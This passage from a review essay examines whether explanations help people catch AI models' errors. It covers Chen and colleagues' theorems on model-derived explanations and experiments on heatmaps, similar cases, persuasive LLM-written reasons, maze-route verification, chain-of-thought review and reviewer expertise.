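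Once the reviewer sees the model's output, their prediction *g*ᴴ(*X*) equals the output *g*(*X*) for that case, however little they know about the model. Being able to predict the output is then no longer useful.

In an emulation task, the reviewer then knows both the right answer and the output, so they only have to compare the two, and *z*ᴴ(*X*) = *z*(*X*) without any explanation. A tired reviewer may still fail to make the comparison, but because of inattention rather than missing knowledge. In a discovery task, the reviewer has only the output and an imperfect idea of the right answer, so people hope that an explanation will help.

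### The two theorems

Chen and colleagues consider an explanation *E* computed from the model alone. Most common methods produce explanations of this kind, including those that score how much each feature contributed to an output. Chen and colleagues prove two results about what such an explanation can do without assumptions about the reviewer's task knowledge.

**Theorem 1.** If the reviewer has not seen the model's output for *X*, *E* can improve their prediction of it, that is, increase the correlation between *g*ᴴ(*X*) and *g*(*X*).

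**Theorem 2.** If the reviewer has seen the output, *E* cannot further improve their knowledge of the right answer, measured by the correlation between *f*ᴴ(*X*) and *f*(*X*), or of the error, measured by the correlation between *z*ᴴ(*X*) and *z*(*X*).

The proofs use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones it influences. A rule called d-separation shows which quantities carry no information about each other once certain others are known.

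In Theorem 1, the model's output depends on *X* and *g*, while the reviewer's guess at that output depends on *X* and *H*. Once *X* is fixed, nothing connects the guess to the output, so they can match only by chance. An explanation connects the two because it comes from *g* and the reviewer can use it when guessing.

The proof of Theorem 2 treats the two types of task separately. In an emulation task the reviewer's knowledge is already perfect, so there is nothing to improve. In a discovery task the proof has two steps. First, *E* comes entirely from the model, so anyone who knew the input and the whole model would learn nothing more about the right answer from it:

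P(*f*(*X*) | *X*, *g*, *E*) = P(*f*(*X*) | *X*, *g*).

This isn't quite enough, because a reviewer knows only the model's output, not the whole model. The second step therefore assumes that *g*(*X*) is the best answer the model can provide. Under that assumption, someone with no task knowledge can do no better than accept the output, with or without the explanation.

Such a person and the model together therefore cannot do better than the model alone at a discovery task. The person may do far better with the model than without it, but that improvement comes from the model's output rather than the explanation.

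Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The model labels a text "sports", and an explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with this label, and can use that to predict future labels, as Theorem 1 allows. But the alien doesn't know what basketball or sports are. If the model labels a report about a bankrupt maker of basketball shoes as "sports", the alien may have predicted that label without knowing it is wrong. A person who reads English would notice the error from the text, and the highlighted word might help them see why the model made it.

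### How task knowledge makes an explanation useful

An explanation can help with *z* if it prompts the reviewer to apply knowledge they couldn't otherwise have used. A judge may believe that race has no place in predicting reoffending, but can't use that belief to challenge a particular prediction until something shows that the model relied on race. Chen and colleagues describe two judgements that a reviewer can then make.

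One is relevance, or whether the model used information that matters. The other is mechanism, or whether it used that information sensibly. Education is relevant to reoffending, for example, but more educated people generally reoffend less. A model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated has used a relevant fact in the wrong direction. The apartment model had this second kind of fault. It was right to count bathrooms, but a reviewer had to know something about homes to doubt the amount it added for the third one.

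These judgements help only if they correlate with the model's errors, and the hotel reviews show how they can fail to. A model trained to detect fake reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The word was informative because the fake reviews in this dataset came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to give specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would consider a city's name irrelevant and trust the model less, but a reviewer who rejected outputs for that reason would have raised false alarms.

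Chen and colleagues see a second use for explanations. A reviewer who wonders why "Chicago" matters might arrive at the theory about missing details, and so learn something new about fake reviews. But the explanation alone can't confirm the theory, because the model would highlight the word even if its link with fakes were an accident of the data. The reviewer would have to check the theory against reviews already known to be genuine or fake.

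### An experiment with invented incomes

Chen and colleagues tested how task knowledge affects people's response to explanations. They recruited 242 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study website, and asked each participant to judge whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw an age, an education level, a prediction, and an explanation that named either age or education as the key to the prediction.

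The researchers made up the predictions and explanations so they could control whether these matched two common beliefs: that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. Every profile described either a 23- to 26-year-old with a master's degree or a 46- to 49-year-old with a middle-school education. Someone with both beliefs would expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less.

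Of the 136 participants who saw the features under their real names, 70 held both beliefs. They agreed with the predictions at these rates:

| Prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the participants' beliefs | Education | 90.71% |
| Fits the participants' beliefs | Age | 83.57% |
| Contradicts the participants' beliefs | Age | 25.00% |
| Contradicts the participants' beliefs | Education | 22.14% |

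The first two rows involve the same types of profile and the same predictions, so the difference comes from the explanation. When the explanation was strange, such as that a graduate earned a lot because they were 24, agreement fell by seven percentage points (*t* = 2.44, *p* = 0.017).

The much larger gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is weaker evidence about explanations, as Chen and colleagues point out, because participants who ignored the explanations would also have rejected predictions that contradicted their own. The last two rows suggest that many did ignore them. In one example, the model predicted a low income for a young graduate. Agreement differed by less than three points between a sensible explanation (youth) and an absurd one (a master's degree), and the paper reports no test of the difference. Participants seem to have relied mainly on their own answer and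 adjusted it slightly in response to the explanation.

Another 106 people saw the same profiles with education and age disguised as "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't use most of their task knowledge. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for people who saw the real names (*t* = 7.29, *p* < 0.001). This would fit the theory that people without task knowledge follow the model. But in the appendix, the figures for each type of profile average about 45% for the disguised features, which would reverse the result. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, this half of the experiment is not good evidence either way.

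The study measured agreement rather than how often people caught errors, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly test the theorems. It shows that people's beliefs about relevance and mechanism can change how they respond to an explanation, but not that this helps them find errors.

### Information about where the model is wrong

Theorem 2 applies only to explanations computed from *g* alone, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding information about *f* and *z*. One simple way is to report the model's track record, for instance that it is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Calculating this figure requires comparing the model's outputs with the right answers, so it contains information that the model alone could not provide.

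Knowing a model's accuracy on different groups of cases can help a reviewer find more errors without learning anything about how the model works. In an invented example, a model labels 100 cases, and a reviewer has time to check 50. Past results show that the model is 90% accurate on one recognisable group of 50 cases and 70% accurate on the other 50. The first group should contain 5 errors and the second 15. A reviewer who picks 50 cases at random can expect to see 10 of the 20 errors, while one who checks only the second group can expect 15.

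The track record can show a reviewer which outputs to check, but the reviewer needs task knowledge to recognise the errors. Each output in the second group is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a reviewer with no task knowledge should accept them all and would catch no errors. A reviewer who recognises 60% of the errors they look at would catch 9 of the 20 by checking the second group, compared with 6 by checking at random. This benefit also depends on the two accuracy figures holding for new cases, and 5 errors still go unchecked.

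A small study supports the idea that information about right answers can help people recognize a model's errors in a way that a feature explanation cannot. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud as they worked with a model. Half predicted incomes and half guessed professions from online biographies. Everyone first answered alone, then saw the same cases again with the model's output and one of two aids. One aid showed how much each feature had contributed to the output. The other showed the two most similar training cases, with the model's output and the right answer for each.

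Adding up the counts in the paper for the two tasks gives:

| | Feature contributions | Similar cases with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, participant right when working alone | 31 of 78 | 38 of 78 |
| Model wrong, participant right with the aid | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |
| Model right, participant wrong with the aid | 16 of 130 | 16 of 130 |

When the model was wrong, participants who saw feature contributions kept only 13 of the 31 right answers they had reached alone, and corrected 3 of their own mistakes. When shown similar cases instead, participants kept 24 of 38 and corrected 10 mistakes, without rejecting right outputs more often. The model's record on those similar cases seems to have been important. Participants corrected 20 of its 23 errors when it was wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 of 33 when it was right about both. Their overall accuracy was 71%, above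 the 60% to 63% they would have reached by simply copying the answers shown. The sample is small and the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

Participants' comments while they worked fit the formal account fairly well. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that participants overrode the model when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when a feature in the explanation looked wrong, or when they saw signs that the model was unreliable on similar cases. The first reason draws on the reviewer's version of *f*, the second on judgements of relevance and mechanism, and the third on *z*.

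Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tried a more elaborate way of adding information from outside the model. In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw SHAP scores for the features. Others saw the same scores, with highlights on the features through which the model added information that people tended to miss. The researchers chose these highlights using true prices and other people's earlier guesses.

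Seeing the model's prediction reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points without any explanation, by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP scores and by 6.94 with the highlights. The ordinary scores had no detectable benefit beyond that of the prediction alone, as Theorem 2 would suggest for people with little knowledge to combine with them. The highlights helped only when the model used two features whose meaning the researchers had deliberately hidden from participants. When the model lacked these features, the reduction was 5.31 points. The experiment measured the average error in participants' price estimates, not whether they caught the model's mistakes, and Guo, Wu and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

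### Ideal reasoners and real ones

Both theorems describe the best that a perfectly rational person could do with the information available. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, take this idealisation further. Their decision-maker knows exactly how every combination of inputs and outputs relates to the right answer. If R is the best average score that this person can achieve with a given set of information, then

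R(input, output, explanation) = R(input, output).

The explanation is calculated from the input and output, and the ideal decision-maker already has both, so the explanation can't add any new information. If they also have all the information available to the model, even the output is redundant.

Together with Theorem 2, this means that explanations can help only reviewers who know something about the task but can't make full use of the input. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe some of these reviewers. One perceives the input imprecisely, and may find an explanation easier to use than the raw facts. Another has the right information but chooses badly, and can compare the features in the explanation with their own view of what matters. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also conclude that someone with no prior information about the task or the model would need direct information about correctness, such as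 the probability that the output is right. This is close to Theorem 2, though they reach it by a different argument.

Mazes are a good example of the middle ground. Suppose a model answers whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. An ideal reasoner would see the answer at once, but a real person has to search. If the model answers yes and draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The explanation saves the person work, though it would not help an ideal reasoner. The person still needs task knowledge, because they have to know what counts as a valid route. The check can confirm a yes answer but cannot refute it, since a line that crosses a wall does not prove that no route exists.

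Fok and Weld agree with Chen and colleagues that task knowledge is necessary, but they doubt that judging a model's reasons will usually be enough. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, which raises no suspicion. When it is right for a bad reason, the reviewer may reject the answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, which most explanations of feature contributions do not do.

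Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that this is too strict. A summary of the model's accuracy does not verify any particular answer, but it can lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. The two groups of 50 cases support this, because the 70% figure would make a reviewer with some task knowledge more effective even though it does not verify a single label. Fok and Weld's warning still applies to explanations that only describe what the model did.

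*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI system as what its information adds to what a person already knows. A more accurate system may add almost nothing for an expert if it has improved only at things the expert already knew. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose knowledge only duplicates the model's will tend to share its errors and have little basis for catching them.

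### Learning about a model over many cases

Reviewers usually see more than one output, and they may learn a model's habits. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend their diagrams over time, so that what the reviewer sees in one case can change what they believe in the next. This matters for a developer who knows the right answers. An explanation of which words the model relies on can reveal a whole class of articles that it will get wrong, which is more useful than learning that it gave one article the wrong topic. The developer learns more about *z* by comparing this better knowledge of *g* with *f*.

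In a discovery task, more experience with the model does not by itself remove the limit. The alien could study the topic model for years and predict every label without learning which ones were wrong. Someone who later learns the right answers can do better, because those answers are information about *f*. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it can go wrong there. They can do this without knowing how the camera calculates exposure.

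### When the output is not the best the model has

The remaining assumption is that the model contains no better answer than the one it gives. Even if true, this supports the claim about *f* more strongly than the claim about *z*. Suppose a model is 51% confident that one review is fake and 99% confident that another is. "Fake" is the best label it can give both, but if its confidence is well calibrated, the first label is much more likely to be wrong. A confidence score can therefore help identify errors even though it comes from the model alone. The reviewer still needs a reason to believe the score is well calibrated, which usually comes from comparing past scores with the right answers.

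The assumption is doubtful for large language models, because *Inside-Out* (2025) found that internal scores in three models ranked answers more accurately than the models' outputs did. In such cases, a tool that read the right internal scores could give even the alien a better answer than the model's own.

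## Explanations shown beside single answers

Reviewers who have to accept or reject a model's answer often see a reason next to it. By the theorem in the previous section, a reason computed from the model alone can't help someone who knows nothing about the task, but most reviewers know something about it. A reason may show them a flaw, such as an X-ray diagnosis being based on a mark outside the lungs. It may also make the answer easier to check, the way drawing the route makes it easier to check that a maze can be solved. Or it may only persuade them to accept more of the model's answers, including wrong ones.

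Overall accuracy can't distinguish these effects, as the earlier invented example of 100 outputs showed, so the most useful experiments report separately what people did when the model was wrong.

### Highlights, similar cases and written reasons

Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. In a text they are coloured words or sentences, and in an image they form a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small square of the image, record how much the model's score for its answer changes, and repeat this across the whole image. The squares that change the score most when covered get the strongest colour. The heatmap shows which areas affected the score, but not how the model used what was in them.

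Another kind of explanation shows similar cases. Software finds the training examples closest to the new input and displays them with their labels.

Written reasons are arguments for the answer. Experts wrote them for some of the earlier experiments, and language models now produce them on request. A language model's written reason is more text from the same model, so it may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what determined the output. Highlights can be unfaithful too, because many of the methods that produce them only approximate the model.

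### Looking for a flaw

Shen and Huang (2020) ran an early test of heatmaps in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* They showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly. The workers saw the correct label, learned that the classifier had got it wrong, and guessed which of five labels it had given instead. Some also saw five heatmaps made by three different methods.

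In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and many workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in each condition and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without them (*p* < 0.01).

The heatmaps did the most harm on photographs where the classifier's mistake seemed to come from the setting, such as a bathroom labelled "shower curtain" although there was no curtain. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 0.59 to 0.41, even though a heatmap that highlights the background should reveal this kind of mistake. There were only 18 such photographs, but accuracy also fell, from 0.84 to 0.66, on the 112 where the wrong label named something that looked similar.

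Workers in this simulation test already knew that the label was wrong, so the test didn't measure whether they could notice errors. The task may also have favoured people without heatmaps. Four of the five options were random labels, so picking the label that best matched the photograph was a good strategy, and five heatmaps may have distracted people from it. Shen and Huang suspected that the heatmaps were not accurate enough, or that heatmaps are a poor way to show what a model is doing.

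Showing people similar cases can make a model's mistakes look more reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested explanations of this kind with a model that reads handwritten digits. When the model read a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation was three training images labelled 0 that looked rather like 6s. People rated how correct each reading was on a scale from 1 to 5. In an experiment with 165 people, they rated the model's mistakes 1.82 on average with these explanations and 1.62 without them. In another experiment, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. The explanations hardly changed the ratings of right answers.

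These shifts are small and near the bottom of the scale, but they are in the wrong direction. People still mostly recognised the mistakes, as one would expect when anyone can read the digit. The similar cases in Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiment helped people catch errors, but those cases also showed how the model had performed on them, whereas Ford and colleagues' cases showed only why a 6 might be mistaken for a 0.

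Professional reviewers should be better at spotting a bad reason. Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe for the University of Michigan in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from real case descriptions, and an AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

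On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant such as low bone density.

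Clinicians know that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia, but to use that knowledge they had to work out that the heatmap's colour over the bones meant the model was responding to the patient's age. Jabbour's interpretation was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a heatmap may fail to expose a flaw even when it highlights the right place and the reviewer has the relevant task knowledge.

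Heatmaps also added little in a different medical task. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, one of the methods Shen and Huang used.

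### Reasons that persuade

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the model in these experiments was nearly always much better than the people. For example, when Lai and colleagues asked people to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people follow this model more often would have looked like a success, even though the model was more accurate on its own.

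Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each right answer. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the model.

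Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some people also saw an explanation. The explanations were words or phrases highlighted by software or an expert for the reviews, and short arguments written by an expert for the LSAT questions. Without explanations, people working with the model did better on all three tasks than either did alone, and adding explanations did not improve the results further. For the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence alone and 88% with highlights for the predicted answer (*p* = .24).

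Average accuracy stayed flat, but Bansal and colleagues found that on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so people who saw the model's answers may have learned to distrust it after watching it make obvious mistakes.

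The researchers also tried to make the explanations less persuasive by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People followed the model less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the model's answer must still find the right one, and must also notice when the model is confident but wrong.

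Two explanations that disagree may also prompt doubt. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which is itself about tutoring decisions, reports earlier findings that people were more likely to question a model when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but that they could be doubly misled when both were wrong.

Later research mostly supports Bansal and colleagues' finding about accuracy. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, summarises a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers, which found no significant difference between showing people a model's output with an explanation and showing the output alone. That average could hide the pattern in the beer reviews, where explanations led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and the two effects cancelled out. There are exceptions, such as *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024).

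Language models can easily write fluent explanations and make them more or less persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the persuasiveness of explanations in a preregistered experiment with 320 people. Participants predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

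Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*F*(3, 312) = 0.91, *p* = 0.44), but how often people followed the model did (*F*(3, 312) = 3.15, *p* = 0.03). The neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People shown only the predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling them apart. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about accuracy, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues saw with an older model and different tasks.

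A more understandable explanation does not necessarily change what people decide. According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues (2025) found that turning SHAP scores into short stories tended to greatly improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not change whether they agreed with its decisions.

### The cost of checking

If reasons often persuade, a reviewer needs some way to resist them. Fok and Weld's condition is that a reason must let people verify the answer. They illustrate it with two explanations that look alike. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, a model answers Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that says so. Asked whether a film review is positive, it answers yes and highlights an enthusiastic opening about the special effects. The encyclopaedia sentence is enough to verify the first answer. But the film review goes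 on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible, so a reviewer who reads only the highlight will accept a wrong answer.

Faithfulness therefore matters less than it seems, at least for a single decision. The highlighted opening misleads even if it is exactly what led the model to its answer. A sentence about Ulm would be useful even if the model had reached its answer some other way. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model is good at.

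Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the model had also done so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so when the results were already known.

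Explanations differ in how much they help a reviewer verify an answer. Fok and Weld suggest that a route through a maze would still save a reviewer most of the work if its last tenth were missing. But a route to one exit does little to show which of three exits is nearest, because the reviewer would have to find the other two routes to compare them.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a problem of costs and benefits. A reviewer can accept the answer with no effort, or make an effort to check it or solve the problem alone. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

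*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would lead the reviewer to the right one, *B* the benefit of correcting it and *C* the cost of the check. An explanation that exposes flaws increases *q*, and one that is easy to verify also lowers *C*. A persuasive explanation lowers the reviewer's estimate of *p*, so checking seems less worthwhile even if nothing else has changed.

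Suppose a model is wrong one time in five and checking always catches the error. If a right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, a check is worth at most a fifth of a cent. If the answer still earns 50 cents but the model is wrong only one time in a hundred, a check is worth at most half a cent. By this reasoning, people will check better models less, although each error they miss does as much damage as before. Accepting an unchecked answer can therefore be sensible even when the answer is wrong, which is why Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on a model only by whether its answer was right.

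Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI suggested an answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The researchers first varied the size of the maze. Without a route, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Adding the route made no detectable difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50). The cost–benefit account predicts the results for easy and hard mazes. An easy maze takes little effort to solve, so the route saves hardly any, whereas in a hard maze following a route is far easier than searching for one. The researchers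 had also expected a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one.

They then gave other people the same routes in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which were tedious to follow. In medium and hard mazes, overreliance was higher than with the highlighted line and no different from having no explanation. A further, exploratory study made the errors more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in the small group of 15 who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

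In hard mazes, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward in exchange for an easier task. They valued the AI's help about 19 credits more when it came with a highlighted line than when it came with written directions.

These studies are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, and that people respond to how hard an answer is to check. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of understanding a model. The people who caught the AI's errors saw that a line went through a wall, but they learned nothing about how any model works, because the researchers simulated the AI and generated its routes themselves.

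The mazes also made errors unusually easy to catch, because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. A real model can give a wrong answer and a reason with no visible defect, as in the film review. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used flawless explanations so that explanation quality would not affect the results, and they acknowledge that real explanations are not as good. They also suggest two reasons why Bansal and colleagues found no benefit. Judging a review may be too easy for an explanation to save effort, and the arguments about LSAT questions may have been too hard to follow.

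### When a language model writes the reason

A language model can now write a reason for nearly any answer, but whether people can check that reason seems to depend on the problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with other aids on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. In each visual puzzle, people chose the missing panel that completed a pattern in a grid of shapes. The participants were university students in science and technology who earned money for each right answer.

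In a small study of 27 students, explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. The students tried visual puzzles alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw the answer (3.66 and then 3.61 out of 5) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

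The main experiments gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of help with ten problems, of which the model had six right and four wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the model's wrong answers that a student replaced with the right one. This is stricter than a catch rate, since a student who rejects a wrong answer and picks another wrong one doesn't count. The groups with figures in the paper's text did as follows:

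| Problem | Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
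| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students with written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors, and those with probabilities recovered from 30 of 80. Students who saw only the answer, or the answer with a heatmap, fell between the two. The test across all four groups gave *p* = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold, so the gap may be due to chance. It may also arise because the two groups saw different models' mistakes. The written explanations came with answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

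The LSAT result is one of the clearest successes for written explanations. Students who saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones than any other group. They were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%, and they were significantly more accurate than every other group (*p* < .001). The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake. Even these students failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

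The contrast between the two tasks fits the idea that people need to be able to check a reason. An LSAT question is a written argument, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to turn words back into shapes, much like the people who had to follow a maze route in words. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest matching the format to the task. They also point out that the experiments differed in the model, the quality of its explanations and the spread of its probabilities, so no single cause is certain. For example, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, which would make those numbers useless as a warning.

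Probabilities may be more useful for deciding which answers a person should review. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect of a program that automatically accepted the model's answer on the visual puzzles when its top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, but recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The program would have kept many right answers that students had overruled, but it would also have accepted a few more wrong ones. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' responses, so the program still needs to be tested with new people.

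Many language models also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that can run to several pages. This gives a reviewer more places to find a mistake, but it takes longer to read. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers showed people the same problems with the reasoning laid out in different formats. People were better at detecting and locating errors with simpler chains of thought, even though they preferred other formats.

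In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in such reasoning complained that it was long, repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble following it when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some looked at the initial plan, and others at the key assumptions. Several turned to evidence outside the reasoning. One searched the web to check a step, and another compared the steps with what they already knew.

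## The reviewer's own skill, attention and AI assistance

The people who searched the web to check a model's reasoning, or compared it with what they already knew, were using resources that don't depend on understanding the model. The most obvious is skill at the task. A reviewer can also choose what to check, form an opinion before seeing the model's answer, or get help from another AI. Recent experiments show that some of these can lower the catch rate, though they all sound as if they should raise it.

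### Skill at the task

Experience can matter far more when an AI is wrong than when it is right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each scan, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the scans correctly:

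| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would therefore learn almost nothing about which radiologists could catch the AI's errors. Even the very experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. The AI was simulated and made mistakes unusually often, so these figures don't predict how radiologists would do with a real product.

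Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar pattern among people using a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code on its own. When the code contained a hidden defect, Python beginners fixed it 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (*p* = .041). The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less, though using such tools often isn't the same as understanding them.

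People's skill at face recognition also varies a lot, and police often rely on a person to confirm a match that an algorithm has proposed. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of how similar faces look with those of six algorithms. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard face-recognition test, and those with higher scores tended to agree more with the algorithms (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports a difference of 15% or more, depending on the algorithm.

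The study measured how much people agreed with an algorithm about the similarity of faces. It did not measure how often reviewers reject an algorithm's false matches, despite the headline in CU Boulder Today. Agreement with a good algorithm suggests that someone is good at recognising faces, but it could also mean that they find the same pairs of strangers confusingly alike and would struggle to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Dobolyi advises measuring how well a reviewer does the task, as one would with a model.

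### Checks that could reveal the error

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. These habits are self-reported, and a check only helps if its result would be different when the output is wrong.

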